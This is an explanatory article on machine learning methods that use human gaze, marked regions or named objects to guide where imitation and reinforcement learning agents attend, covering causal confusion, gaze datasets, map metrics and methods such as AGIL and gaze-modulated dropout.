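# Learning Where to Attend from Human Guidance

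## Why a learning agent may need to be told what matters

Learning where to attend from human guidance is a family of machine learning methods in which a person, the trainer, shows a learning agent which parts of its input matter for a task. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as one that plays a video game, moves a robot arm or drives a simulated car. The trainer's guidance can be a recording of where they looked, a region they marked on an image, or a feature they named. The agent learns from this guidance along with the usual training material, such as demonstrations of the task. Researchers developed these methods because an agent that receives a whole camera image can do very well in training while relying on the wrong part of it.

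### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the driver's recorded actions with little error, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it. When A drives, no human presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car does not slow down for a pedestrian.

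The function by which an agent turns what it observes into an action is its policy. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its policy so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use an Atari video game as their example: the agent observes the screen, chooses a joystick action, and gets its reward from the score. Imitation learning does without a reward. The agent has recordings of a demonstrator instead, and the simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation, as ordinary supervised learning. For $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$, training looks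 for the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(o_i), a_i),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Behavioural cloning often works. Zhang and colleagues cite a small drone that flew along a forest trail after training on pictures from cameras that a hiker had worn, each paired with the direction in which the hiker walked.

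The formula does not distinguish the cause of an action from whatever happens to accompany it. De Haan and colleagues describe an observation as a list of features, some unknown subset of which causes the expert's action. The other features may still correlate with the action because the previous moment influences both. For example, a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, and the brake light is on. Causal confusion occurs when an imitating agent relies on a feature that accompanies the right action in the demonstrations but does not cause it. Work on human guidance usually calls the misleading feature itself, here the light, the "confounder", but in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the confounder is the hazard on the road, which causes both the braking and the light.

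### Why more demonstrations do not settle it

More data of the same kind is unlikely to correct network A. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for four seconds. The light is still off in the first of the forty braking frames and on in the other thirty-nine. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore gets thirty-nine of the forty right, and it makes one more mistake just after the driver releases the pedal. Recording a thousand more stops in the same way would not change those proportions. The pedestrian's safety depends on the frame in which the driver starts to brake, and that frame is also nearly the only evidence against the rule.

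De Haan and colleagues built a version of this situation into five standard test tasks, including the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each game, they printed a symbol on the screen that showed the demonstrator's previous action, as a stand-in for the brake light, and in the other they left the screen unchanged. They then trained networks of identical design on the same demonstrations. Both sets of networks reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back for testing. When the networks played the games themselves, the scores of those trained without the symbol approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level or never reached it. More data can therefore help, perhaps because it contains more of the rare informative frames, but it helps slowly and not reliably.

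The Pong result is more worrying because the network given the symbol had lower error on the held-back demonstrations but played worse. The normal way to choose between two models is to test them on held-back examples, which here would have meant choosing the worse player. Those examples also come from the expert, so the symbol predicts the action in them as well as it does in training. When the agent plays, its own previous action determines the symbol, so the symbol no longer predicts what the expert would do.

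De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out human actions better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. The path is useful to a driver, but the previous action can also be inferred from it.

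One cure is to experiment. Someone who switches the brake light on and off at random and watches the driver will soon see that the light has no influence. De Haan and colleagues automated this kind of search, either by running candidate policies and comparing their rewards or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. On the two simplest tasks, running the policies closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. But the search is large in principle, because $n$ features allow $2^n$ possible sets of causes. The 30 numbers they used to summarize a Pong screen allow more than a billion. The search also requires an agent that can safely try bad policies, or an expert who is available for questions.

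Reinforcement learning avoids this trap, because a policy that waits for the brake light crashes and earns little reward. But it needs a lot of experience. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a single video game, and on a real road many such samples would be accidents.

### What pointing adds

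An action label such as "brake" concerns the policy's output, as does a judgement of an action. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues call evaluative feedback, a trainer watches the agent and gives each action a value, in the simplest case good, neutral or bad. If the car rolls on and the trainer answers "bad", the agent has evidence that it should have braked, but that evidence is equally consistent with braking for a pedestrian, a red traffic light or a dashboard light. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour have the same problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The learned reward depended on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

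A trainer who marks the pedestrian, or looks at the pedestrian while braking, shows the agent which part of the input matters. The word "brake" alone does not convey this. In *Human Gaze Assisted Artificial Intelligence*, a review of gaze research, Zhang, Saran and colleagues argue that pairs of states and actions leave the demonstrator's intent ambiguous, and that gaze can show why the driver slowed down.

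A hint about what matters can determine which rule a network learns when the labels fit more than one. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, generated coloured images of five by five pixels in two classes that either of two rules could separate perfectly. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed in colour. In the other class, neither was true. Their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they marked the corners as irrelevant in some of the images and penalized the network for being sensitive to marked pixels, it learned the top-row rule instead, although the class labels were unchanged. Fifty marked images, 0.2% of the data, were enough when every training step included some of them.

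The marks in that experiment were correct by construction, but a human trainer's marks may not be. A mark on a traffic light also shows only where to look, not whether the colour or the shape matters, or how to respond. If an engineer already knows that the dashboard is the problem, masking it is simpler, as network B shows. Pointing is more useful when nobody has listed the false cues in advance, or when the relevant part of the scene changes from one frame to the next.

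The idea has several sources. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) observed that people training a simulated robot used the reward signal to steer its next action as well as to judge its last one. They therefore gave trainers a separate way to point the robot to an object. In a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures. In 2017, Ross and colleagues applied a related idea to classifiers by having an annotator mark what a model should ignore. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues listed attention as one of five forms of human guidance beyond ordinary demonstrations, along with evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals and demonstrations without recorded actions.

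### The senses of "attention"

These methods connect two things that the literature calls "attention", one in a person and one in a network. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) distinguishes overt from covert attention in people. Overt attention shows in where the eyes point. People see sharply only in a central patch about as wide as a finger at arm's length, so they move their eyes several times a second to bring that patch to what they need, and an eye tracker records the position directly. Covert attention involves no eye movement, as when a person attends to something at the edge of vision. Hermann von Helmholtz demonstrated it in the nineteenth century by staring at a pinhole of light in a dark room while he attended to a region away from it. An eye tracker can't measure covert attention directly, so psychologists infer it from performance.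 They cue a person to attend to one spot while the eyes stay still, and the person does worse when the target appears somewhere else.

On the machine side, the first of three quantities is the activation map, which gives the strength of a network's internal responses at each image location. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a method that uses gaze to train imitating agents, computes this map from the last image-processing layer. It takes the absolute value of every response, averages over all the filters at each location, rescales the results to sum to one, and enlarges the map to the size of the image.

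Attention weights belong to networks with a built-in mechanism for dividing their reading among parts of the input, above all the transformer, the design behind current language models. The network computes a score $e_i$ for each part and converts the scores into weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)},$$

which add up to one. It then passes on the weighted sum of the parts. The weights are available from any run of the network, though Lindsay warns that they do not always explain its behaviour.

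A saliency map estimates how much each part of the input affects the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small area of the screen around one point, run the network again, and measure the change:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur around the point $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ stands for the network's raw scores for the possible actions. Repeating this across the screen gives the map. (In older computer vision a "saliency map" is something else, a prediction of which places will catch a human eye because of their colour, edges or contrast.)

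Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on a problem similar to the brake light. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most likely action, and trained agents to predict the expert's policy. These agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them from sound agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference. Of 31 students who watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, 48% at first judged the agent with the hints to have the more robust strategy, and 26% did after seeing the maps.

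The five senses of "attention" can pick out different parts of a single scene. When a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian waiting at each kerb, the driver's eyes may rest on the empty road between the two while covert attention covers both. In *Eye fixation during multiple object attention is based on a representation*, participants who had to attend to several targets at once chose steady resting points for their eyes that never fell on any of them. Suppose a network that has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on receives the same view. Its activation map might be strongest over a bright shop front, whose sharp edges excite many filters even if later layers don't use them. Its attention weights might peak on the stripes of the crossing. Its saliency map would peak on the brake light, because blurring the light is what changes the decision.

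Greydanus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. Yet as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost none of the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfit to one predictable opponent.

The effect of human guidance therefore depends on which two senses of attention the method connects. At the crossing, an eye tracker would record a gaze directed at bare asphalt. Training the activation map to match that recording would make the network respond more strongly to the asphalt, but the brake light could still determine when the car stops.

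## What trainers provide: gaze, marked regions and named objects

Trainers can show a model where to attend through their gaze, by marking a region or by naming an object. An eye tracker films the trainer's eyes and estimates where on the screen the trainer is looking, up to a thousand times a second. To mark a region, the trainer draws a box around it. To name an object, the trainer says or types a phrase such as "the pedestrian", or picks it from a list, and software then has to find the object in the image.

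### Cost, precision and intention

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze a freely available source of data because demonstrators move their eyes anyway, though they also note that recording it may be costly. To record gaze during robot demonstrations, *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) needed a 300 Hz eye tracker, regular calibration, and hardware triggers to synchronize the gaze with the robot's cameras. Software can also estimate gaze from a webcam or a phone, but trackers differ in accuracy as well as price, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their review of gaze research.

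Once the equipment is set up, recording gaze is much faster than drawing boxes. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded about 7.9 million actions in video games, along with the players' gaze, in 117 hours of play. If marking the image for each action took five seconds, the whole set would take about another 11,000 hours.

Annotation tools reduce that burden by letting software do the drawing. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that collects several types of human feedback for reinforcement learning, including "visual feedback". This feedback is a list of boxes, each stored as the positions of its edges, $(x_{\min}, y_{\min}, x_{\max}, y_{\max})$. An object detector first outlines every object it recognizes and tracks it through the clip, so the annotator only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. In the paper's example, an Atari screen with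 people, a key, monsters and ladders, the annotator removes the ladders. This method is somewhere between drawing and naming, because the annotator chooses among objects the software has already outlined.

Gaze points, boxes and names are precise in different ways. The tracker in Atari-HEAD was off by 0.56 cm on average, on a screen 64.6 cm wide. A gaze point has no extent, though, so it does not show whether the player was looking at a whole car or at its front bumper. A box shows the extent but also includes any background inside it. A name is only as precise as the software that finds the object, and it applies to everything of that name. The word "enemy" therefore does not show which of five enemies the player was watching, as an eye tracker would. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that Atari players often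 focus on a few of several identical objects.

Trainers draw boxes as advice, but players don't direct their gaze as advice, and their eyes go to whatever flashes or moves as well as to what they need. But a box reflects what the trainer believes matters, and the trainer can be wrong. Experienced drivers, for example, may not realize how much they rely on movement at the edge of their vision, and so never mark it. Similarly, whether a ladder is irrelevant depends on whether the character has to climb it next. Annotators can also be careless or confused, so Yuan and colleagues filtered their crowd workers' answers twice to reduce the noise.

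### From eye positions to a gaze map

An eye tracker produces a list of coordinates and times, but a network that works on images needs image-shaped input. The usual conversion places a two-dimensional Gaussian at each recorded position, which is a blurred spot that is highest at the gaze point and falls off smoothly in all directions. The result is a gaze map, which is the size of the image and weights each location by how much a human looked there.

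Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, note that researchers commonly set the spot's width to a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. This is roughly the size of the patch that people see sharply, and it also allows for the tracker's error. The Atari-HEAD players sat 78.7 cm from the screen, where one degree covers about 1.4 cm.

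One spot per frame leaves out what the player saw a moment ago and still remembers. GABRIL, the imitation method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, therefore builds the map for frame $i$ from the gaze in the frames around it:

$$\bar{g}_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\!\left([x_{i+j},\, y_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\right).$$

Here $(x_{i+j}, y_{i+j})$ is the gaze position $j$ frames later, or earlier if $j$ is negative, and $k$ is the number of frames included on each side. $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian centred on that position, and the identity matrix $I$ makes it equally wide in all directions. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below one, so the factor $\alpha^{|j|}$ gives distant frames less weight, and the width $\gamma\beta^{-|j|}$ grows with distance in time to allow for objects that have moved since the player looked at them. A final step rescales the map to run from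 0 to 1.

For Atari, the settings were $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 15$. Gaze in the current frame has a weight of 1 and a width of 15 pixels, while a fixation three frames away has a weight of $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and a width of $15/0.99^3$, or about 15.5 pixels. The widening is slight, so nearly all the fading comes from $\alpha$. If the sum includes enough frames in both directions, the weights add up to about 5.7, and the current frame contributes less than a fifth of the total.

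If the fifteen-pixel width refers to the agent's 84-by-84-pixel images, each spot also covers far more than the area a player sees sharply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the width by hand for each environment.

The sum gives more weight to fixations, when the eyes rest briefly on one place, than to saccades, the rapid jumps between fixations. Suppose a player watches an enemy for five frames, and in the sixth the tracker records the eyes mid-jump. In the map for the sixth frame, the mid-jump position gets a weight of 1, while the enemy's position gets 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 + 0.17, or about 1.9.

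GABRIL can include future frames in the gaze map because it uses the map only in training, when the whole recording already exists. Future frames are useful because the player's eyes are likely to land on objects that are about to matter. If an enemy enters from the left and the player looks at it two frames later, the map for the current frame already gives the enemy a weight of 0.49. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) also averages gaze maps over past and future frames, and gives the current one the most weight.

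### Atari-HEAD and the paused game

Atari-HEAD was designed largely to keep gaze and actions matched to the correct frames, since no formula can repair a recording in which either is matched to the wrong one. Four amateur players played 20 games they knew, mostly in 15-minute sessions with rests in between. The researchers calibrated the eye tracker on 16 points before each session and measured its error on the same points afterwards.

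Unusually, the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could also hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed.

The main reason was reaction time. People need 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond to what they see, and at the normal 60 frames a second the game advances 15 to 18 frames in that time. In one Breakout example, the ball was falling to the left of the paddle and the correct action was "left", but the player responded 17 frames later, too late to catch the ball. The recording also paired "left" with the wrong frame, and behavioural cloning would have learned from that pair.

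A fast game also leads players to miss things. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, one player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken. The player had no time to move their eyes and respond. Some decisions also need several looks. In Frostbite, one easy frame took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. If the game does not pause, the player makes the later looks on later frames or not at all.

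The players did well under these conditions, roughly matching or beating the world records in eight games, though the comparison favours them because the records come from normal play. Banayeeanzade and colleagues nevertheless got low scores when they tried ordinary behavioural cloning on Atari-HEAD, and suspected that the demonstrations were suboptimal. They recorded 1,160 minutes of their own, with the games running at 10 to 20 frames a second. The players' scores in Atari-HEAD make their explanation doubtful. Good play may be harder to imitate when the player can stop and think, because the plan behind a move is not visible on the screen.

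### Comparing two maps

To judge how well a network predicts gaze, or how closely an agent's attention resembles a person's, researchers need a number for the similarity of two maps. Let $Q$ be the human map and $P$ the other one, with values $Q_i$ and $P_i$ at pixel $i$. The first common measure is the correlation coefficient,

$$CC(P,Q) = \frac{\sigma(P,Q)}{\sigma(P)\,\sigma(Q)},$$

where $\sigma(P,Q)$ is the covariance of the two maps and $\sigma(P)$ and $\sigma(Q)$ are their standard deviations. It is 1 when the maps rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

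$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i Q_i \ln\!\left(\frac{Q_i}{P_i + \epsilon} + \epsilon\right).$$

It is zero when the maps are equal, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The two measures penalize different errors. Suppose the view of the pedestrian crossing is divided into four regions (the left pedestrian, the right pedestrian, a shop front and the sky) and a driver looks equally at the two pedestrians. The human map is then (½, ½, 0, 0). If an agent's map is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), its attention to the shop front is a false alarm. If another agent's map is (1, 0, 0, 0), it misses the right pedestrian.

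The correlation with the human map is 0.58 for both agents. The KL divergence is 0.41 for the agent with the false alarm and about 17 for the agent that misses a pedestrian, using Guo and colleagues' value of $\epsilon$. Without $\epsilon$, the divergence for the miss would be infinite. Correlation therefore penalizes false alarms and misses equally, while KL divergence penalizes misses much more heavily.

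Bylinskii and colleagues took gaze maps for 300 photographs and set a random quarter of the pixels with above-average values to zero. The average correlation with the original map fell from 1 to 0.85. The KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map.

Guo and colleagues report both measures because a player can attend to something without looking at it. They argue that a feature matters if a human looks at it, but can also matter if nobody does. An agent may therefore be right to respond to a place where nobody looked, and KL divergence penalizes such responses only lightly.

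A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), uses only the ranking of the values in a map. It is roughly the probability that the map gives a higher value to a place where the person looked than to a randomly chosen place elsewhere. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Faint false alarms across the image barely lower the score. On the photographs, a map that always predicted the centre of the image had an AUC of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.38. One viewer's gaze predicted the other viewers' gaze only slightly better by AUC, at 0.80, but clearly better by correlation, at 0.53.

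### Predicting gaze on frames nobody has watched

An agent in training soon reaches situations that are not in the recordings. Guo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents make many more mistakes than expert players and do not reach the late stages of the games. Researchers therefore train a second network to predict where a person would look in frames that were not recorded.

The network in Atari-HEAD takes four consecutive frames as input, because one frame does not show which way a bullet is flying. Three layers condense the frames into a coarse grid of visual features, and three more expand the grid into a predicted gaze map. Training reduces the KL divergence between the predicted maps and the recorded ones. Each game has its own network, which can then produce a map for any frame of that game.

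Guo and colleagues trained such networks on 80% of the gaze data for six games and tested them on the rest. The average AUC was 0.968, the correlation 0.562 and the KL divergence 1.411. The AUC is close to the maximum of 1, but the correlation is well below it. Still, the networks clearly learned something about the games, since in Atari-HEAD an older model that predicts gaze from colour, brightness and edge orientation did about as well as guessing.

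The networks don't need much data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *AGIL*, an earlier study with three players and eight games, that 15 minutes of gaze data brought the AUC above 0.94 in seven of the games and above 0.88 in Ms. Pac-Man. When they trained networks on one player and tested them on another, the average correlation was 0.387, against 0.478 when they used the same player for both. The networks therefore learn some habits particular to one person. Zhang and colleagues add in their review that two people who look at different things may have different goals, so an average of their gaze might suit neither.

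A predicted map can be better than a recorded one. The eyes point to one place at a time, but when a player has to divide attention between two enemies, the predicted map can have a peak on each. It is also less noisy and remains available when the agent plays alone.

However, the test frames come from the same expert play as the training frames, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the model predicts gaze in the bad positions that a poor agent gets into. Pani and Yang rely on prediction even more heavily. They had no gaze recordings for their robot data, so they used a pretrained network known for predicting gaze in first-person video. This assumes that people would look at the predicted places while operating the robot.

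In Uni-RLHF, a network likewise learns from the annotators' boxes to produce a map for each new image.

### Glances, look-aheads and the corner of the eye

Suppose a driver glances at a billboard for three frames and then looks back at the road. GABRIL's formula suppresses saccades, but this glance is a fixation, so it isn't suppressed. With the Atari settings, the billboard gets a weight of 0.7 + 1 + 0.7 = 2.4 in the map for the middle frame, or 42% of the total. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded whole episodes in which the demonstrator was distracted, but they accept that even an expert may look at a confounder.

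Occasional glances probably do little harm, because they are not regularly connected with what the driver does and many other frames outweigh them. A dashboard light that catches the driver's eye every time it comes on would be worse, because the gaze map would then point the agent to the feature it is supposed to ignore. A trainer drawing boxes would leave out the billboard, and would also leave out the light if they knew it was only an effect of braking.

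Looking ahead causes a different problem, because the object matters later but not yet. Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, had 23 people put up a tent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They studied look-ahead fixations, in which a person looks at an object, looks elsewhere, and only later handles it. For example, someone assembling a pole might glance at the corner of the tent where the pole will go.

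Only 35% of these looks came within ten seconds of the action they related to, and more than half were at objects for a later subtask. GABRIL's future frames can't connect looks and actions that far apart, because ten seconds is 100 frames at ten frames a second, and a weight of $0.7^{100}$ is practically zero. The map would mark the tent corner as relevant to assembling the pole. Sullivan and colleagues could not definitively separate looks that served planning from incidental ones.

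In *Just-in-time* (2024), a study of tasks without a fixed order of steps, people searched the scene early on, and the looks that direct and guide an action came just before it began. For a robot that handles objects, gaze just before each movement may therefore be a more reliable guide than gaze at other times. In a fast video game, gaze probably leads action by so little that the neighbouring frames cover the gap.

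A gaze map can leave out objects that the player tracks with peripheral vision. Guo and colleagues report that Atari players rarely look at the character they control. In Breakout, a player who watches the ball still has to know where the paddle is, but the gaze map may be almost empty there. A gaze-prediction network would reproduce the omission because it learned from the same recordings. If an agent attends to the paddle anyway, the correlation between its attention map and the human map falls, while the KL divergence changes much less. A trainer who instead reviews a detector's list of objects would be unlikely to deselect the paddle.

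## Feeding human attention to the agent as input

Once a network can predict a map of where a person would look, the most direct way to use the map is to give it to the agent along with the image. Attention Guided Imitation Learning (AGIL) did this in 2018. Later methods changed how the map enters the policy or used predicted gaze to choose which part of the image the agent receives in high resolution.

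### AGIL's two pathways

AGIL has two networks. The gaze network predicts a gaze map $G$ for the current game frame $I$. The policy network learns from the players' key presses, and it has two parallel pathways. One processes the original frame. The other processes the frame multiplied by the map, pixel by pixel, so that places with a high weight stand out and places with a weight near zero turn almost black. The network then averages the outputs of the two pathways:

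$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f_1(I) + f_2(I \odot G)\right].$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two pathways, $\odot$ is the pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $z$ contains a score for each of the 18 possible joystick actions. The agent turns the scores into probabilities and samples an action from them.

Zhang and colleagues kept the original frame so the policy could still use things the player remembered but was no longer looking at. They also tried blurring each frame away from the recorded gaze point to mimic the retina, but that design needs recorded gaze even when the agent plays alone.

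The masked frames helped most in games where the player has to watch several things at once. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy network chose the same action as the player in 61.6% of test frames, against 46.0% for plain behavioural cloning. In Ms. Pac-Man the figures were 70.6% and 54.6%, while Freeway and Riverraid showed no gain. Zhang and colleagues explain the Seaquest result with frames that contain two identical enemies. The player moves left for one and up for the other, and the gaze shows which enemy the player is responding to.

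Average scores rose in all eight games, by between 3% in Freeway and 1,144% in Breakout. The Breakout percentage is so large because the score started at only 1.6. It rose to 19.9, while the best human score in the same data was 508. In Seaquest, the agent scored 789 and the best player 201,130. In Centipede, AGIL beat DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning method, with fewer than 170,000 training samples to DQN's 200 million.

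Part of the gain may have little to do with human attention. The gaze network takes in four frames and the policy network takes in only the current one, so the predicted map could also indicate which way the ball is moving in Breakout. The second pathway also makes the policy network larger, which can improve a policy by itself.

### An extra channel, a gate and uneven dropout

In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) left the image intact and added the predicted map as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. Instead of using eye tracking, they had an annotator click on the places that mattered for a task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper, and software placed a Gaussian spot on each click. They annotated only 10 frames for each real-robot task, and a second network learned from these to produce maps for all the others. An off-the-shelf network for finding prominent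 objects could not replace the annotations because it reliably outlined the robot arm but missed the drawer handle.

Liang and colleagues also compared several ways of using the map in reinforcement learning on four simulated robot tasks. The average success rate was 46% with the plain image, 36% with the image multiplied by the map, 58% with the map as an extra channel, and 5% with the map alone. More than half of the extra channel's advantage over the plain image comes from one task, opening a drawer, where the plain-image results varied widely between training runs. But multiplying the image by the map gave worse results than the plain image on all four tasks.

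In a second design, a transformer first learned to fill in hidden patches of images and maps together, and the policy then used the transformer's internal features. The success rate was 48% without maps, 57% when maps were used only in this pretraining, and 65% when the policy also received them while acting. On a real robot arm, the full method succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, compared with 14 without maps.

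Gaze is not always informative, so *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) adds a gate, a small network that outputs 1 (open) or 0 (closed) for each frame. The policy multiplies the whole predicted gaze map by the gate's output and combines the result with features of the unmasked frame. When the gate is closed, the method amounts to plain behavioural cloning. In the Breakout sequence the paper describes, the gate opened as the ball came towards the paddle and closed when the ball moved away, when the player's movements hardly matter. Across six games, the gate was open in 7% to 37% of frames.

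The gated agent outscored AGIL in five of the six games and roughly tied with it in Breakout. Thammineni and colleagues report all five differences as statistically significant, but their figures for Centipede do not support this. The gated agent averaged 13,023 and AGIL 12,099 over thirty games each, with standard deviations above 4,000, and the gap could easily have arisen by chance. A gate that opened at random did clearly worse than the learned one, so the timing mattered. The gated agent also matched the players' actions less often than AGIL in four games, including three where it scored higher. Accuracy on recorded frames was a poor predictor of game scores, as it was for the Pong agents of de Haan and colleagues.

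Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, objected to treating gaze as one more image, since most of a gaze map is close to zero and the network has to grow to process it. They used the map to control dropout instead. Dropout is a standard form of regularization that sets a random selection of a network's internal responses to zero in each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Ordinary dropout treats all locations alike. In the gaze-modulated version, the probability of keeping a response at location $(i,j)$ is

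$$K_{ij} = (1-p) + p\,G_{ij},$$

where $G_{ij}$ is the gaze map scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $p$ is the highest dropout rate. With their setting of $p = 0.7$, responses at the peak of the map always survive, and responses where nobody looks survive 30% of the time. After training the randomness stops, and the network multiplies each response by $K_{ij}$ instead.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with training data from two tracks. The steering error was about the same as with ordinary dropout on those tracks, but 23.5% lower on three new ones. When the network drove on an unfamiliar track with other cars, it completed 88.9% of its overtaking manoeuvres, against 67.6%, and the average distance between infractions rose from 0.40 to 0.61 km. Drivers mostly look straight ahead, so they also tried replacing the gaze map with a fixed spot in the middle of the image. Real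 and predicted gaze both gave lower steering errors than the fixed spot on new tracks. They did not repeat that comparison when the network was driving.

The gains in these studies cannot be used to rank the methods, because each group used its own tasks, data and baseline. Banayeeanzade and colleagues re-ran several of the methods side by side in 2025.

### When the predictor misses an enemy

All these methods depend on the predicted map while the agent acts, and the map can be wrong. In *Imitation Learning for Active Neck Motion Enabling Robot Manipulation* (2025), the predicted gaze normally lands on the object the robot needs, but it can land elsewhere when the object is at the edge of the view.

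Suppose a Seaquest agent gets further than any of the recordings. A familiar enemy approaches from the left, and an enemy with a new shape enters from the right. The gaze network has no examples of players looking at that shape, so it gives the familiar enemy a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of 0.02. Both enemies have a brightness of 200 on a black background. What the policy receives at the new enemy's position depends on how the map enters:

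| How the map enters | New enemy present | No enemy there |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask (delete everything below a weight of 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Soft mask (multiply by the weight) | 4 | 0 |
| Soft mask that keeps at least 30% | 63 | 0 |
| Extra channel | 200, with 0.02 beside it | 0, with 0.02 beside it |

With the hard mask, the policy gets the same input whether or not the new enemy is there, so it must choose its action the same way in both cases. Only a better map can change this, not more training of the policy.

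The soft mask leaves a trace of the enemy, which a network could in principle amplify. Training does little to encourage this, because objects that the mask dimmed in the demonstrations rarely affected what the player did. A floor of 30% makes the enemy faint but plainly visible. Gaze-modulated dropout has such a floor, but applies it to the network's internal responses rather than to the pixels.

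The extra channel removes nothing from the image. The policy may still ignore the enemy if it has learned to respond only to objects with a high value in the fourth channel, but further training can correct this, for example through reinforcement learning in which the agent loses points each time the enemy hits it. ViSaRL's results fit this ordering, since the mask did worse than the plain image and the extra channel did better. Liang and colleagues suggest that masked images may look too similar for the policy to tell them apart. They did not test how much of the drop in performance came from errors in the predicted maps.

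AGIL falls between masking the image and adding the attention map as an extra channel. Its first pathway still receives the enemy at full brightness, but averaging it with the masked pathway can cancel its preference for dodging. If the first pathway scores "dodge" 2 points above "shoot left", and the masked pathway scores "shoot left" 3 points above "dodge", the average favours shooting by half a point. A gate that closed on this frame would help, but Thammineni and colleagues' gate uses the same image features as the gaze network and learned from the same expert play, so it has no obvious way to detect that the map is wrong.

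### Spending resolution where a person would look

Cropping and foveation (named after the fovea, the sharp centre of the retina) reduce the size of the image by keeping fine detail only around the predicted gaze point, whereas masks and extra channels do not. Xia, Kim and colleagues' *Periphery-fovea multi-resolution driving model guided by human attention* is an early example from driving. Its model predicts a car's speed from dashboard video by processing the whole frame in low resolution and adding high-resolution regions, which it learned to select using drivers' gaze.

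Gaze input can matter for a robot doing precise work, such as threading a needle. In *Gaze-based dual resolution deep imitation learning for high-precision dexterous robot manipulation* (Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2021), an operator controlled a robot arm through a headset that showed the robot's camera view and tracked the operator's eyes. The system shrinks each image from 1280 by 720 pixels to 128 by 72, predicts the gaze point from the small version, and cuts a patch of 142 by 120 pixels around that point from the original. A needle's eye ten pixels wide in the original would be one pixel wide in the small image but stays ten pixels wide in the patch. Together, the two images have less than 3% of the original's pixels. The robot uses the small image for fast movements towards an object and the patch for slow, precise ones.

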